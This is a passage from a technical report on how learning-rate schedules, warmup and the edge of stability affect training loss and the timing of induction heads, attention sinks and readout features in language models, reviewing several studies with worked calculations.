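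In a second experiment, with 300-million-parameter models, Wang, Liu and Chen matched the ratio of batch size to learning rate as well as the accumulated learning rate. One run lowered the learning rate, and the other raised the batch size instead. For example, where the first run made ten small updates, the second made a single update ten times as large on the same text. The two loss curves nearly coincided when plotted against the accumulated learning rate. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the accumulated learning rate and the ratio of batch size to learning rate therefore seem to be enough to predict the loss well.

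However, the right clock depends on the optimizer. For Muon, a newer optimizer that also normalizes its updates, the curves lined up only when the researchers summed the squares of the learning rates. They chose this rule from short calibration runs and didn't derive it. Under this rule, the sum grows as $t^3/3W^2$ during warmup, so halving the warmup would make a circuit that forms during it appear 37 percent sooner, instead of 29 percent.

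Noise could change when a circuit forms as well as how low the loss gets. In the one-weight example, if random errors early in training doubled $w$ from 0.01 to 0.02, the circuit would form about 15 percent sooner, and if they halved $w$, it would form later by about as much. The effect is modest because the formation time depends on the logarithm of the starting weight, but it is still half as large as the shift that the clock predicts from halving the warmup.

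### Where a higher rate stops meaning faster

A learning rate can also be too high for the small-rate approximation. In a direction where the loss has curvature $h$, each update multiplies the remaining error by $1 - \eta h$. With a curvature of 20, a rate of 0.09 gives a factor of $-0.8$, so the error changes sign at each update but shrinks. A rate of 0.11 gives $-1.2$, so the error grows. In general, the error grows when the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$.

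Raising the learning rate can reverse the order of learning even below this limit. Topollai and Choromanska use a model in which each direction has its own fixed curvature. Take one direction with a curvature of 1 and another with a curvature of 3:

| Learning rate | Error left after one update, curvature 1 | Error left after one update, curvature 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80 percent | 40 percent |
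| 0.6 | 40 percent | 80 percent |

At the lower rate, the model learns the steeper direction faster than the flatter one. At the higher rate, which is also stable, it overshoots in the steeper direction and learns the flatter one faster. The accumulated learning rate can't describe this change, because using it as a clock means assuming that a higher rate speeds up everything by the same factor. The example shows only that a fixed order isn't guaranteed at high learning rates, since circuits are not single directions of constant curvature.

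Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness usually rises during training until it reaches this limit of $2/\eta$, then stays just above it. The loss fluctuates over short periods but keeps falling in the long run. When they cut the learning rate from $2/200$ to $2/300$, the sharpness immediately began to rise again, from about 200 towards 300. Runs with different learning rates therefore share a path only until the run with the higher rate reaches its limit. With small batches, the sharpness doesn't settle at one value, but it still depends on the learning rate and the batch size.

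The clock is still useful in this regime for comparing runs. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) describes a fork experiment in which one copy of a network continues at the old learning rate and the other at a lower one, and compares the copies at equal accumulated learning rate. Both copies train on full-dataset gradients, so any difference between them must come from the size of the updates, not batch noise.

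None of these loss experiments measured when a circuit formed. Liu and colleagues limit their claims to the loss, and note that runs with matching losses can still differ in their internal representations. A shift in timing could also have little effect on the average loss gap over a whole run. Suppose a circuit formed 200 updates later in one of two otherwise identical runs of 20,000 updates, and the loss was 0.05 higher in between. The average gap would be only 0.0005, well below the gaps that Liu and colleagues count as a match. There is also some evidence that internal mechanisms don't always follow the clock. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports weaker attention sinks at lower learning rates even when the accumulated rate is the same. Testing the clock on induction heads would require measuring the heads' attention in runs with different warmups or peak rates,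 and checking whether they form at the same accumulated learning rate.

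## What warmup does to training

Engineers use warmup because many networks train badly, or not at all, when the learning rate starts at its peak. If training progress depended only on the accumulated learning rate, warmup would just delay learning, by about half its own length for anything that forms after it ends, and engineers would have little reason to use it. The reasons networks train badly without warmup suggest that it could also affect whether a circuit forms and which version of it a network ends up with.

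### The stability condition

Each gradient descent update multiplies the error in a direction of curvature $h$ by $1-\eta h$, so the error shrinks only if $\eta h < 2$. The table shows a single weight that starts at 1 and should reach 0, on a loss with curvature 10.

| Learning rate | $\eta h$ | After 1 update | After 2 updates | After 10 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
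| 0.10 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.19 | 1.9 | −0.9 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 2.0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.21 | 2.1 | −1.1 | 1.21 | 2.59 |

Learning is fastest at $\eta h = 1$. Just below the limit it is slow again, because each update overshoots the minimum by almost the full distance.

In a network, the steepest direction sets the limit on the learning rate, which is $2/\lambda$ for a sharpness of $\lambda$. Training can recover from exceeding this limit because the curvature changes as the weights move. In the usual recovery, which *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2024) describes, the weights swing back and forth along the steep direction and the loss rises. The swings carry the weights to a flatter region, where the limit is above the current learning rate, and the loss falls again. If the learning rate is too far above the limit, the sharpness doesn't fall in time and training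 diverges.

### Moving to flatter regions

Warmup raises the learning rate gradually, so that each overshoot is small enough for training to recover in this way. *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning* (Gilmer, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2021) proposed this explanation, and Kalra and Barkeshli later extended it to Adam. In the 2021 paper, an image classifier without normalization layers diverged within three updates at a learning rate of 0.1. With a linear warmup that reached the same rate at update 1,000, the classifier's sharpness fell gradually and it trained successfully.

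In several of the models tested, the sharpness stayed close to $2/\eta$ for much of the warmup, whatever its length. As the learning rate rises from 0.01 to 0.1, that value falls from 200 to 20, so the rising rate pushes the network towards flatter regions. Networks that started in flat regions could train at the high rate without warmup.

Kalra and Barkeshli found that the process depends on how the sharpness would change on its own. Some networks start in a flat region and become sharper as they train. The rising learning rate lowers the limit while the sharpness increases, and once the two meet, the network goes through repeated small instabilities until warmup ends. Standard transformers trained with plain gradient descent tend to behave this way because their normalization layers keep the initial outputs small.

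Other networks start in a sharp region and naturally move to flatter ones, which raises the largest learning rate at which training is stable. As the learning rate increases during warmup, it exceeds this rising limit only a few times, causing separate instabilities, or perhaps never if warmup is slow enough. A long warmup mostly gives these networks time to flatten on their own.

Adam has a different stability limit. It rescales each weight's update, so Kalra and Barkeshli measured the curvature after the same rescaling. With Adam's usual momentum setting of 0.9, the limit for this rescaled sharpness is about $38/\eta$. In a small image classifier with a peak learning rate of 0.001, the limit at the peak was about 38,000, but the rescaled sharpness started at around a million and then fell quickly. Under Adam, networks that are flat by the ordinary measure can therefore behave like networks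 that start out sharp.

Adam also recovers slowly from a bad start. A spike in the loss brings very large gradients, and Adam's running average of their squares stays high long after the gradients have shrunk. This keeps the updates small, whatever learning rate the schedule sets. A model with too short a warmup could therefore learn slowly for a while even though its accumulated learning rate is rising fast. In the worst runs, some layers output only zeros and the model stopped improving.

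### How large the early updates are

Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024) offer a possible explanation other than curvature. In *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training*, they argue that warmup works by offsetting early updates that are too large. They trained a 124-million-parameter language model for 5,000 updates. Without warmup, the loss fell faster at first, but a run that reached the same peak learning rate through a 250-update warmup soon had a lower loss and kept that advantage until training ended.

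Kosson and colleagues found three reasons why early updates are too large:

- **Adam's start-up correction.** Adam scales up its momentum in the first updates to make up for having little history. If successive gradients are mostly noise, this makes the first update about 4.4 times as large as later ones.
- **Small initial weights.** They make the effective learning rate highest at the start.
- **Similar gradients.** Early in training, different pieces of text push the weights in much the same direction. Their effects add up instead of partly cancelling, so the hidden states change a lot even when the weights change by a normal amount.

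They then modified the optimizer to remove these causes. Warmup still had a clear advantage when every update had a fixed size. Fixing the angle by which each update turned the weights only reduced the advantage. Adding stronger momentum and reversing the start-up correction eliminated it, and the run without warmup then performed best. This is fairly good evidence that warmup matters because of the size of the early updates, though nearly all of it comes from one small model.

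Kosson and colleagues also question how much curvature can explain, because normalization makes it partly arbitrary. When a weight matrix's scale doesn't affect the output, doubling the matrix cuts the measured curvature to a quarter without changing what the network computes. But the explanations based on curvature and on how fast the weights turn are more compatible than this suggests. Under Adam, doubling such a matrix halves both the rescaled sharpness and the angle of each update, so a network that is too sharp for its learning rate often also has weights that turn too fast.

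The lasting gap is harder to explain. In a small image classifier, the damage from large early updates was most closely related to the number of dead units, which output zero for every input and so stop learning. If something similar happened to the components that a circuit needs, warmup would affect more than when the circuit forms.

### How long warmup should last

In Topollai and Choromanska's quadratic model, warmup can leave a lasting benefit even when every learning rate in the schedule is stable. The model has one flat direction and one steep one. Suppose their curvatures are 0.04 and 1 and the peak rate is 1.95, just below the stability limit of 2. The next table gives the error left in each direction after ten updates, each of which multiplies the error by $1-\eta h$.

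| | Flat direction | Steep direction |
|---|---|---|
| No warmup | 44 percent | 60 percent |
| Warmup over ten updates | 64 percent | 0.003 percent |

Warmup slows learning in the flat direction, as the clock predicts. It greatly speeds learning in the steep direction, because the rising rate passes through values near 1, where one update removes nearly all the error in that direction. At the peak rate, each update removes only 5 percent of that error.

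After the tenth update, both runs use the same learning rate. The error shrinks by 8 percent per update in the flat direction and by 5 percent in the steep one, so the steep error eventually dominates in the run without warmup. If the steep direction starts with a twentieth of the flat direction's loss, the run with warmup has the higher loss until about update 52 and the lower loss after that.

This reversal requires the steep direction to be the slower one at the peak rate. If $h_s$ is the curvature of the flat direction and $h_e$ that of the steep one, both shrink equally fast at

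$$\eta_c = \frac{2}{h_s + h_e}$$

which is 1.92 in the example. In a long run with a peak rate below $\eta_c$, the best choice is no warmup. Above it, the best warmup is a fixed fraction of the run, and the fraction grows with the peak rate.

Topollai and Choromanska found much the same pattern in language models with 60 to 350 million parameters, which they trained with Adam and then held at the peak rate. For the 60-million-parameter model, they report these best warmups, in updates, for runs of different lengths:

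| Peak learning rate | 8,000 updates | 32,000 updates | 128,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 256 | 256 | 768 |
| 0.001 | 128 | 768 | 1,500 |
| 0.005 | 768 | 4,000 | 30,000 |

Another comparison used two stable runs with a high peak rate and warmups of different lengths. The run with the longer warmup was still behind when both warmups had ended, but it later overtook the other. The accumulated learning rate can't explain the overtaking, because that run had the lower total throughout.

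In runs of 128,000 updates, tuning the peak learning rate and warmup together gave best warmups of 23 percent of the run for the smallest model, 39 percent for the middle one and 31 percent for the largest. These are far longer than the typical 1 to 5 percent. The best peak rates were also high, at 0.004 to 0.005, compared with 0.0003 to 0.001 for Pythia models of similar sizes. At rates closer to Pythia's, the best warmups were short.

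The two-direction model explains the reversal better than it explains these lengths. As long as the peak rate is stable, the best fraction in a long run can't exceed $2h_s/h_e$, which is 8 percent in the example. A best fraction of 39 percent would require the flat direction to have at least about a fifth of the steep direction's curvature. Topollai and Choromanska also show that batch noise alone can produce the reversal. Large early updates spread error from steep directions into flat ones, where it decays slowly. A longer warmup reduces this spread.

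The results held up in several checks. Adding a final decay left the best warmup unchanged in 22 of 30 comparisons and favoured a longer one in the other eight. With Muon as the optimizer and at higher peak learning rates, longer runs again did best with longer warmups. But the best warmup length is only loosely determined, because in 92 of 132 comparisons at least two of the tested warmups came within 0.002 of the lowest loss.

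Kalra and Barkeshli seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. In their experiments, final performance depended mainly on the peak rate, and a longer warmup at the same peak brought only a marginal gain. The disagreement may be mostly about what counts as marginal. At 128,000 updates, Topollai and Choromanska's models with a warmup of about 1,000 updates had a loss only 0.014 higher on average than those with the best warmup they tested.

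Runs with similar final losses could still differ greatly in when a circuit forms. If a circuit needs 1,000 peak-rate-equivalent updates, the clock predicts it will form at update 1,500 with a warmup of 1,000 updates, and at update 10,000 with a warmup of 50,000.

### Language models at the edge of stability

The accumulated learning rate should be most reliable as a clock for training while the learning rate is well below the stability limit. Cohen and colleagues found that when sharpness is plotted against the accumulated learning rate, runs with different rates follow the same curve until each reaches its limit. *Edge Flow* (2026) shows the same for the loss. Researchers call the region around the limit the edge of stability. Whether language models also train there is harder to check, because measuring their curvature takes a lot of compute.

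Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, tested more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs of models with 43 to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with a simple approximation that keeps the local slope and curvature fixed. They then simulated further training on this approximation at several learning rates to find the lowest rate at which the weights diverged. If this critical rate is close to the learning rate actually in use, the model is at the edge of stability.

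In the approximation, the simulated weights diverge at any learning rate along directions that curve downwards, although real training stays stable. Cai and colleagues first had to correct this by adding just enough upward curvature to cancel the effect. In one example, the corrected simulation was stable at the training rate and at 0.8 times that rate, but diverged at 1.2 times.

Many of the checkpoints were at the edge, but small batches were one exception. The smallest model spent much of its training at the edge with batches of 512 or 1,024 sequences, but could stay below it for nearly the whole run with smaller batches. Pythia's batches contain more text than any of these, so the Pythia models may well have trained at the edge too, although the batch size at which models start to do so varies with the data.

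The learning rate was the other main factor. When it dropped, it was suddenly well below the critical rate, and the model left the edge. After a moderate drop, the critical rate sometimes fell until the model was at the edge again, but after a large enough drop, the critical rate stayed high for the rest of the run. Late decay can therefore move a model into a regime where the simple approximation works again, and abilities may appear there under quite different conditions from those that appear early.

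A peak rate can also be too high for the network to adapt to. At a peak of 0.04, the critical rate averaged about a tenth of the rate in use, and the final loss was worse.

### When the learning rate decides whether a feature forms

The peak rate can even determine whether a network learns a particular feature. Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues (2022), in *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"*, give a small example in which they could work out why. The input is a list of $d$ numbers. All of them contain random noise, and one also contains a signal, which is either positive or negative. The network has to give the sign of the signal:

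$$f(x) = a^-\sum_{i=1}^{d}\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i+b) + a^+\sum_{i=1}^{d}\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i+b)$$

The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. A negative bias $b$ sets every number smaller in size than $|b|$ to 0, which removes most of the noise. The bias starts at zero, so the network has to learn a negative one.

Ahn and colleagues trained this network with $d = 200$ at many learning rates, with the same accumulated learning rate in every run. The bias hardly moved at rates below about 0.0006, but above that it became clearly negative and test accuracy rose. The runs would have ended in about the same place if accumulated learning rate were the right measure of training progress.

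They explain this with a simplified model of early training. Let $A = d(a^- + a^+)$, which measures the imbalance between the two output weights, and let $g(b)$ be the average output of the ReLU when its input is noise. When $A$ is small, each update gives approximately

$$A \leftarrow \Bigl(1-\tfrac{1}{2}\eta d^2 g(b)^2\Bigr)A, \qquad b \leftarrow b - \tfrac{1}{4}\eta A^2 g(b)\,g'(b)$$

The first rule multiplies $A$ by $1-\eta h$, where the curvature $h$ depends on the bias. The second rule lowers the bias as long as $A$ is not zero, whatever its sign.

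At $b = 0$, $g(b)^2$ is $1/2\pi$, so the stability condition becomes $\eta < 8\pi/d^2$, or 0.00063 for $d = 200$. At a learning rate of 0.0005, each update multiplies $A$ by $-0.59$, so the imbalance soon disappears and the bias barely moves. At 0.00075, the factor is $-1.39$, so $A$ alternates in sign and grows, and every swing lowers the bias. A lower bias makes $g(b)$ smaller, which reduces the curvature until the swings die out, leaving the network with a negative bias that it learned only because training was unstable.

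In the simplified model, a warmup spent below the threshold would probably delay the feature rather than prevent it from forming. $A$ would shrink during warmup, then grow again once the rate passed the threshold. Even if $A$ had shrunk to a ten-billionth of its original size, growth of 39 percent per update would restore it in about 70 updates. The peak rate determines whether the feature forms, and warmup matters mainly if it is needed to reach that rate safely.

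Ahn and colleagues' exact threshold holds only for the simplified model, but they also saw biases fall steadily in a much deeper image classifier trained at high learning rates. They used gradient descent on the full dataset, without Adam or batch noise, so the result shows that this can happen, but not that it happens in language models. Later work has mostly developed the theory. According to Ahn and colleagues, a 2023 follow-up by Song and Yun extends their results to more complex models. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives a smooth curve, the central flow, that gradient descent follows beyond the limit, where gradient flow no longer describes it. Such a curve could perhaps replace gradient flow as the basis for a clock in unstable training.

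### What warmup could do to a circuit

These studies measure loss, accuracy, curvature or a single bias. None of them measures when a circuit forms, so their implications for induction heads are still only possibilities.

Warmup may only delay the circuit's formation. If so, runs with different warmups would form the circuit at about the same accumulated learning rate, and its heads would then be equally strong across runs.

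Warmup may also allow a circuit to form that otherwise never would. Without warmup, a run could lose the components the circuit needs, or fail to train at the peak rate the circuit requires, and then the circuit would not form however long training continued. Its permanent absence could be hard to distinguish from a long delay, because an early gradient spike can also keep Adam's updates small for a long time. The accumulated effective learning rate wouldn't reveal this slowdown, since it adjusts for the size of the weights but not for Adam's running averages of past gradients.

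Warmup may also change which solution the network finds. Two runs could both learn to continue repeated text but use different attention heads, or rely on the context to different degrees. The lasting loss gap that Kosson and colleagues found is compatible with this, but also with slightly worse learning throughout the network.

When experiments vary the peak learning rate but give every run the same short warmup, the runs with the highest peaks are also the least stable. Instability could delay a circuit or prevent it from forming in those runs, even if a higher peak rate would make it form sooner with a longer warmup.

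## Experiments that change warmup and peak learning rate

The most direct way to test whether a schedule changes when a circuit forms is to train the same model on the same data under several schedules and examine each copy's internals. Very few researchers have done this, and their studies are mostly small and track different mechanisms.

### Induction heads with and without warmup

The most relevant experiment is in *Emergence of Induction Head Depends on Learning Rate Schedule*, a short exploratory blog post by Qu and Liu from January 2026. They trained a two-layer transformer with 12 attention heads per layer on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. They suspected that induction heads are too delicate to form at a large learning rate.

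They tested the model on ten random tokens repeated five times and took the highest prefix-matching score of any head as the model's score. Chance would give about 0.1.

Qu and Liu compared three learning rates, trying each one from the first update and again after a linear warmup of 100 updates. They stopped each run when the sum of its learning rates over all updates reached 3, so the runs with lower rates got proportionally more updates. If the schedule affected only the speed of training, all the runs should have got equally far.

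| Learning rate | Updates to reach a total of 3 | Induction heads at a constant rate | Induction heads with warmup |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6\times10^{-5}$ | 50,000 | No | No |
| $6\times10^{-4}$ | 5,000 | No | Yes |
| $6\times10^{-3}$ | 500 | No | No |

The two runs at $6\times10^{-4}$ had different learning rates only in their first 100 updates, yet only the run with warmup formed induction heads. The accumulated learning rate can't explain this. A warmup of 100 updates reduces it by the equivalent of about 50 updates at the peak rate, so the run without warmup had a slightly higher total throughout and should have formed induction heads slightly sooner. The result fits better with the idea that very large early updates can do lasting damage, as Kosson and colleagues found for the loss.

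The failure at $6\times10^{-3}$ is not very surprising, since this is six times the highest peak rate of any Pythia model, and warmup can't help if the peak is too high. Qu and Liu extended the run that used warmup to 5,000 updates, ten times the original length, and still found no induction heads.

The failure at $6\times10^{-5}$ is harder to explain. The clock should be most accurate at low learning rates, and this run trained on far more text than the successful one. It may also have been long enough. Pythia 1B had at least one induction head by update 1,000, when its accumulated learning rate was only about 0.1. The failed run's total was nearly 30 times that, though totals from different models aren't strictly comparable.

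These results would be important if they held up, but they are preliminary. The post doesn't mention repeating any run with another random seed, so any of the failures could be due to a single unlucky run. It also doesn't give the batch size, which matters for judging whether 5,000 updates were enough. In the regression by Aoyama and colleagues, cutting the batch from 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens to four delays formation from about 2,900 updates to about 4,800. If the post's runs used small batches, a modest further delay would push formation past 5,000 updates and look the same as a failure to form.

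Other researchers have also trained models that formed induction heads at a constant learning rate. Singh and colleagues used a rate of $10^{-5}$, lower than any in the table, though their task was artificial. Qu and Liu report that the heads they got from artificial data rarely did well on repeated random strings, so the two findings may concern somewhat different mechanisms.

Qu and Liu also varied the length of the warmup to a peak learning rate of $6\times10^{-4}$. Of the lengths they tried, 100 updates produced induction heads soonest. By the clock, another 100 updates of warmup would delay heads that formed at around update 2,000 by only 2.5 percent. In Aoyama and colleagues' repeated runs with batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formation time varied by about 7 percent between seeds. Single runs can therefore show the effect of a much longer warmup, but not which of two short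 warmups produces induction heads sooner.

Adding a cosine decay made little difference. Induction heads still formed at a peak of $6\times10^{-4}$ and not at $6\times10^{-3}$. Over a whole run, a cosine that falls to a tenth of the peak lowers the accumulated learning rate by about 45 percent, so Qu and Liu are wrong to reason that decay hardly changes it. But most of that loss comes late. Two-fifths of the way through, the total is only about 11 percent lower, so the clock also predicts a small effect on a circuit that forms in the first half of the run.

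### When warmup doesn't help

Another experiment separates the effect of warmup from that of the peak learning rate. *Phase Space Attention* (2026) studies a modified attention layer that can perform induction without a second layer. With the modification's adjustable strength set to 1 and a constant learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$, the model's accuracy stayed at chance. Warming up to the same rate didn't help, but dividing the rate by nine did.

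The paper had concluded that induction was impossible above a strength of about 0.9, but this result showed that the limit applies only at the original learning rate. The paper now warns that its other failures at high strengths were also observed at only one learning rate.

At a strength of 0.8, warmup and a lower rate each worked in one of two runs, and both failed runs were still improving when they ended. The experiment used few seeds and an unusual architecture, so it is weak evidence about ordinary transformers. But it shows that a failure caused by the learning rate can easily look like a limit of the architecture. The same could be true of Qu and Liu's failures at $6\times10^{-3}$, where warmup also made no difference.

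### Changing the readout's learning rate

He and colleagues ran a more carefully controlled experiment, but on the readout rather than attention heads. They trained four models with 31 million parameters from the same initial weights on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data. The baseline used a peak learning rate of 0.001 and a warmup of 1,430 updates. One run multiplied only the readout's learning rate by 0.25, and another multiplied it by 4. The fourth kept the baseline learning rates but halved the warmup to 715 updates.

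To follow how the readout's row for each token develops, He and colleagues fitted a sparse dictionary, a set of directions called features. Combining a few features can approximately rebuild any row. Each feature applies to a group of tokens, and its strength can rise and fall over training. The researchers recorded the checkpoint at which each feature was strongest and took the median of those checkpoints. They also recorded the checkpoint at which the features' strengths had changed most since the previous checkpoint.

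| | Readout rate × 0.25 | Baseline | Readout rate × 4 | Half the warmup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median feature peak, in updates | 128 | 64 | 32 | 64 |
| Largest change, in updates | 2,048 | 1,024 | 512 | 1,024 |
| Features that peak early and then fade | 0% | 22% | 68% | 44% |
| Final validation loss | 3.405 | 3.381 | 3.369 | 3.350 |

A higher readout rate made the readout develop earlier by both measures. It also changed when information became visible in the outputs. He and colleagues trained a probe to predict which of four frequency classes the next token would belong to, and compared its predictions with the model's own. The probe predicted better early in training, but the model caught up by update 1,024 in every run except the one with the slow readout, where it took until update 2,048.

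Swapping readouts between checkpoints gave a similar result. In the run with the slow readout, decoding the hidden states from update 256 with the readout from update 512 lowered the loss by 0.91 nats. In the run with the fast readout, no other checkpoint's readout did better than the model's own.

A researcher who uses outputs to date when abilities appear could therefore get different dates from two runs that differ only in the readout's learning rate. The hidden states may also differ between the runs, because the gradients for the other layers pass through the readout, so changing its learning rate changes what those layers learn.

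Early in training, at update 128, the run with the fast readout had a loss 1.20 nats below the baseline, but by the end all four runs were within 0.06 nats of each other. The learning rate was still almost at its peak when the runs stopped, so it's unclear whether the losses would have stayed this close through a full decay.

He and colleagues trained only one model per condition. They fitted three dictionaries to each, which checks the fitting method but not the variation between training runs. The readout holds about 42 percent of the parameters in these small models, compared with about 10 percent in Pythia 1B, so the readout's learning rate may matter less in larger models.

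### What halving the warmup should have done

He et al. conclude that halving the warmup did not change the readout's timing in their checkpoints. This could be evidence against the clock only if the shift the clock predicts is large enough to detect with those checkpoints.

The predictions in the next table are this report's own calculations, not He and colleagues', and use the formulas for peak-rate-equivalent updates. The calculations assume that the baseline dates are exact and that the readout's timing depends only on its own accumulated learning rate. The last row is for a fifth run, which He and colleagues trained but left out of their comparison.

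| Run | Median feature peak, predicted | Recorded | Largest change, predicted | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout rate × 0.25 | 128 | 128 | 2,181 | 2,048 |
| Readout rate × 4 | 32 | 32 | 512 | 512 |
| Warmup of 715 | 45 | 64 | 724 | 1,024 |
| Warmup of 5,720 | 128 | not reported | 2,048 | not reported |

Quadrupling the readout's learning rate halves the predicted number of updates before the circuit forms, which matches the recorded timing. Halving the warmup length divides the predicted number by only 1.41. A shift of that size can easily fall between the saved checkpoints, which are at powers of two up to update 2,048.

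The grid also makes the agreement in the first two rows less exact than it looks. A largest change recorded at update 1,024 could have happened at any point between updates 512 and 1,024. The date of the largest change moved by a factor of between 2 and 8 from the slowest readout to the fastest, whose learning rates differ by a factor of 16. This rules out both a fixed date and a date inversely proportional to the learning rate, which would have moved by a factor of 16.

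The clock predicts the null result for the date of the largest change. In the baseline run, the changes recorded at updates 1,024 and 2,048 were almost equal, which suggests that the true date was close to 1,024. Dividing that by 1.41 gives about 724, which is still above 512 and so within the same interval between checkpoints.

The median feature peak is harder to reconcile with the clock. The predicted median, update 45, lies between the checkpoints at updates 32 and 64, so the measured median could have landed on either. But He and colleagues also report that the whole distribution of feature peaks stayed the same. If the peaks were spread smoothly over training, a shift by a factor of 1.41 would have moved roughly half of them to the previous checkpoint. The clock can still be right only if most features peak at about the same time, so that the checkpoint spacing rounds them all in the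 same direction. This is only weak evidence against the clock, because it comes from one pair of runs.

Other measurements suggest that the shorter warmup did speed things up:

- At update 1,024, the loss was 0.52 nats below the baseline. By then the run had done the equivalent of about 670 updates at the peak rate, compared with 370 in the baseline.
- The early gap between the probe and the outputs was smaller. At update 512 it was even smaller than in the run with the fast readout.
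- The share of features that peak early and then fade was 44 percent, about halfway between the baseline and the run with four times the readout rate.

The clock predicts roughly this halfway position, because halving the warmup has the same effect on early training as doubling the learning rate. But He and colleagues caution that these shares depend on the exact rules for classifying features. Also, the share of features that persisted throughout training dropped from 40 percent to 1 percent, which is nearly as low as with the fast readout rather than halfway between the two runs.

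The excluded run could provide a better test. Its warmup of 5,720 updates was longer than the whole run of 4,769, so it never reached the peak rate. That is a good reason to leave it out of a comparison of final losses, but it doesn't matter for events during warmup. The run's warmup was four times the baseline, so the clock predicts that both dates will double, a shift of one full checkpoint. He and colleagues have released the checkpoints, so anyone can check this without training a new model.

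He and colleagues didn't measure induction heads, but the same checkpoints could be used to look for them. If the heads formed at update 1,000 in the baseline, the clock predicts that they would form at update 2,000 with four times the warmup. The saved checkpoints should show that shift, but would miss the smaller one from halving the warmup. The median feature peak comes much earlier, after the equivalent of one or two updates at the peak rate, so its timing is weak evidence about circuits that form hundreds of updates later.

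### Attention sinks at equal accumulated learning rate

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* comes closest to directly testing what sets the timing of attention head formation. The researchers trained models with about 60 million parameters on 5 billion tokens sampled from the Pile, in batches of 1 million tokens. The learning rate warmed up for only 100 updates before a cosine decay began. They counted a head as a sink if it gave the first token more than 30 percent of its attention on average.

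At a peak rate of $4\times10^{-4}$, sinks appeared between updates 1,000 and 2,000. At lower rates they appeared later, as the clock predicts. The researchers then trained for more updates at the lower rates, keeping the product of peak rate and number of updates constant. The table shows the percentage of heads that were sinks at the end of each run.

| Peak learning rate | Sinks after 20,000 updates | Updates in the matched run | Sinks in the matched run | Validation loss in the matched run |
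|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8\times10^{-4}$ | 32.2 | 10,000 | 23.4 | 3.79 |
| $4\times10^{-4}$ | 18.2 | 20,000 | 18.2 | 3.73 |
| $2\times10^{-4}$ | 11.2 | 40,000 | 16.8 | 3.68 |
| $1\times10^{-4}$ | 2.9 | 80,000 | 6.3 | 3.67 |

After the same number of updates, the highest learning rate had produced 11 times as many sinks as the lowest. When the accumulated learning rate was matched instead, the ratio fell to 3.7. Training speed therefore seems to account for much, but not all, of the effect.

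The remaining difference doesn't come from weak overall training, because the matched run with the fewest sinks had the lowest loss. Batch noise also seems unlikely to explain it. A lower learning rate adds less noise for the same accumulated total, but so does a larger batch, and the share of sinks stayed between 16 and 18 percent when the batch size increased eightfold, from 0.25 to 2 million tokens.

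Weight size could be part of the explanation. Raising weight decay from 0 to 0.5 increased the share of sinks from 15 to 41 percent, while validation loss rose only from 3.72 to 3.80. The study matched the accumulated learning rate but not the effective learning rate.

Repetition in the data is a more serious problem for the comparison. The run at the highest rate read its 5 billion tokens twice, while the run at the lowest rate read them 16 times. In the same study, models trained on samples of only 50 or 100 million tokens hardly formed sinks at all. The lower-rate runs had as many distinct tokens as the higher-rate ones, but the extra repetition could still have reduced the number of sinks.

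The matched comparison also counts sinks only at the end of training. A lower learning rate left the model with fewer sinks at the same accumulated learning rate, but the final count can't show whether the first sinks also formed at a higher accumulated learning rate.

### Attention sinks in larger models

Later studies varied the learning rate in larger models, although none set out to match the accumulated total. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) ran the largest of these experiments, training models with 7 billion parameters, usually on 100 billion tokens. It reports perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss, so lower is better.

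Some of its runs happen to have similar accumulated learning rates. The estimates in the next table are relative to the baseline, ignore warmup, and assume that each run with decay followed a cosine to the baseline's minimum of $3\times10^{-5}$.

| Run | Estimated accumulated learning rate | Sinks, percent of heads | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak of $7.5\times10^{-5}$ | 0.3 | 18.6 | 11.8 |
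| Peak of $1.5\times10^{-4}$ | 0.5 | 31.8 | 10.7 |
| Peak of $3\times10^{-4}$ (baseline) | 1.0 | 46.0 | 10.1 |
| Baseline without decay | 1.8 | 56.8 | 10.7 |
| Peak of $6\times10^{-4}$ | 1.9 | 51.5 | 10.0 |
| Baseline with twice the tokens | 2.0 | 63.3 | 9.5 |
| Peak of $1.2\times10^{-3}$ | 3.7 | 39.2 | 10.2 |

The share of sinks broadly rises with the accumulated learning rate until the peak rate gets too high. The paper attributes this pattern to how well training went, because settings that hurt optimization mostly reduced the number of sinks too. That can't be the whole explanation, since removing the decay worsened perplexity but increased the number of sinks. Spending longer at a high learning rate fits that result better.

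The three runs with totals of about 1.8 to 2.0 allow a rough comparison with the small models. The run with the higher peak rate had the fewest sinks of the three, at 51.5 percent, while the run with half that peak rate and twice as many tokens had 63.3 percent. The small models showed the opposite, with fewer sinks after a longer run at a lower rate.

Repeated training text might explain the difference, if the longer run in the larger model used new text instead of the same sample again. But the comparison also uses learning rates close to the point where raising the rate further reduces the number of sinks, so both studies could be right about the range of rates they tested. A cleaner experiment would redo the matched runs in the small models with enough text to avoid repetition.

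Smaller differences in learning rate can give much less regular results. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026), models with about a billion parameters had sink rates of 54 percent at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$, 68 percent at $4\times10^{-4}$ and 33 percent at $5\times10^{-4}$. The drop between $4\times10^{-4}$ and $5\times10^{-4}$ is large for such a small increase, so it probably reflects variation between runs as well as the learning rate.

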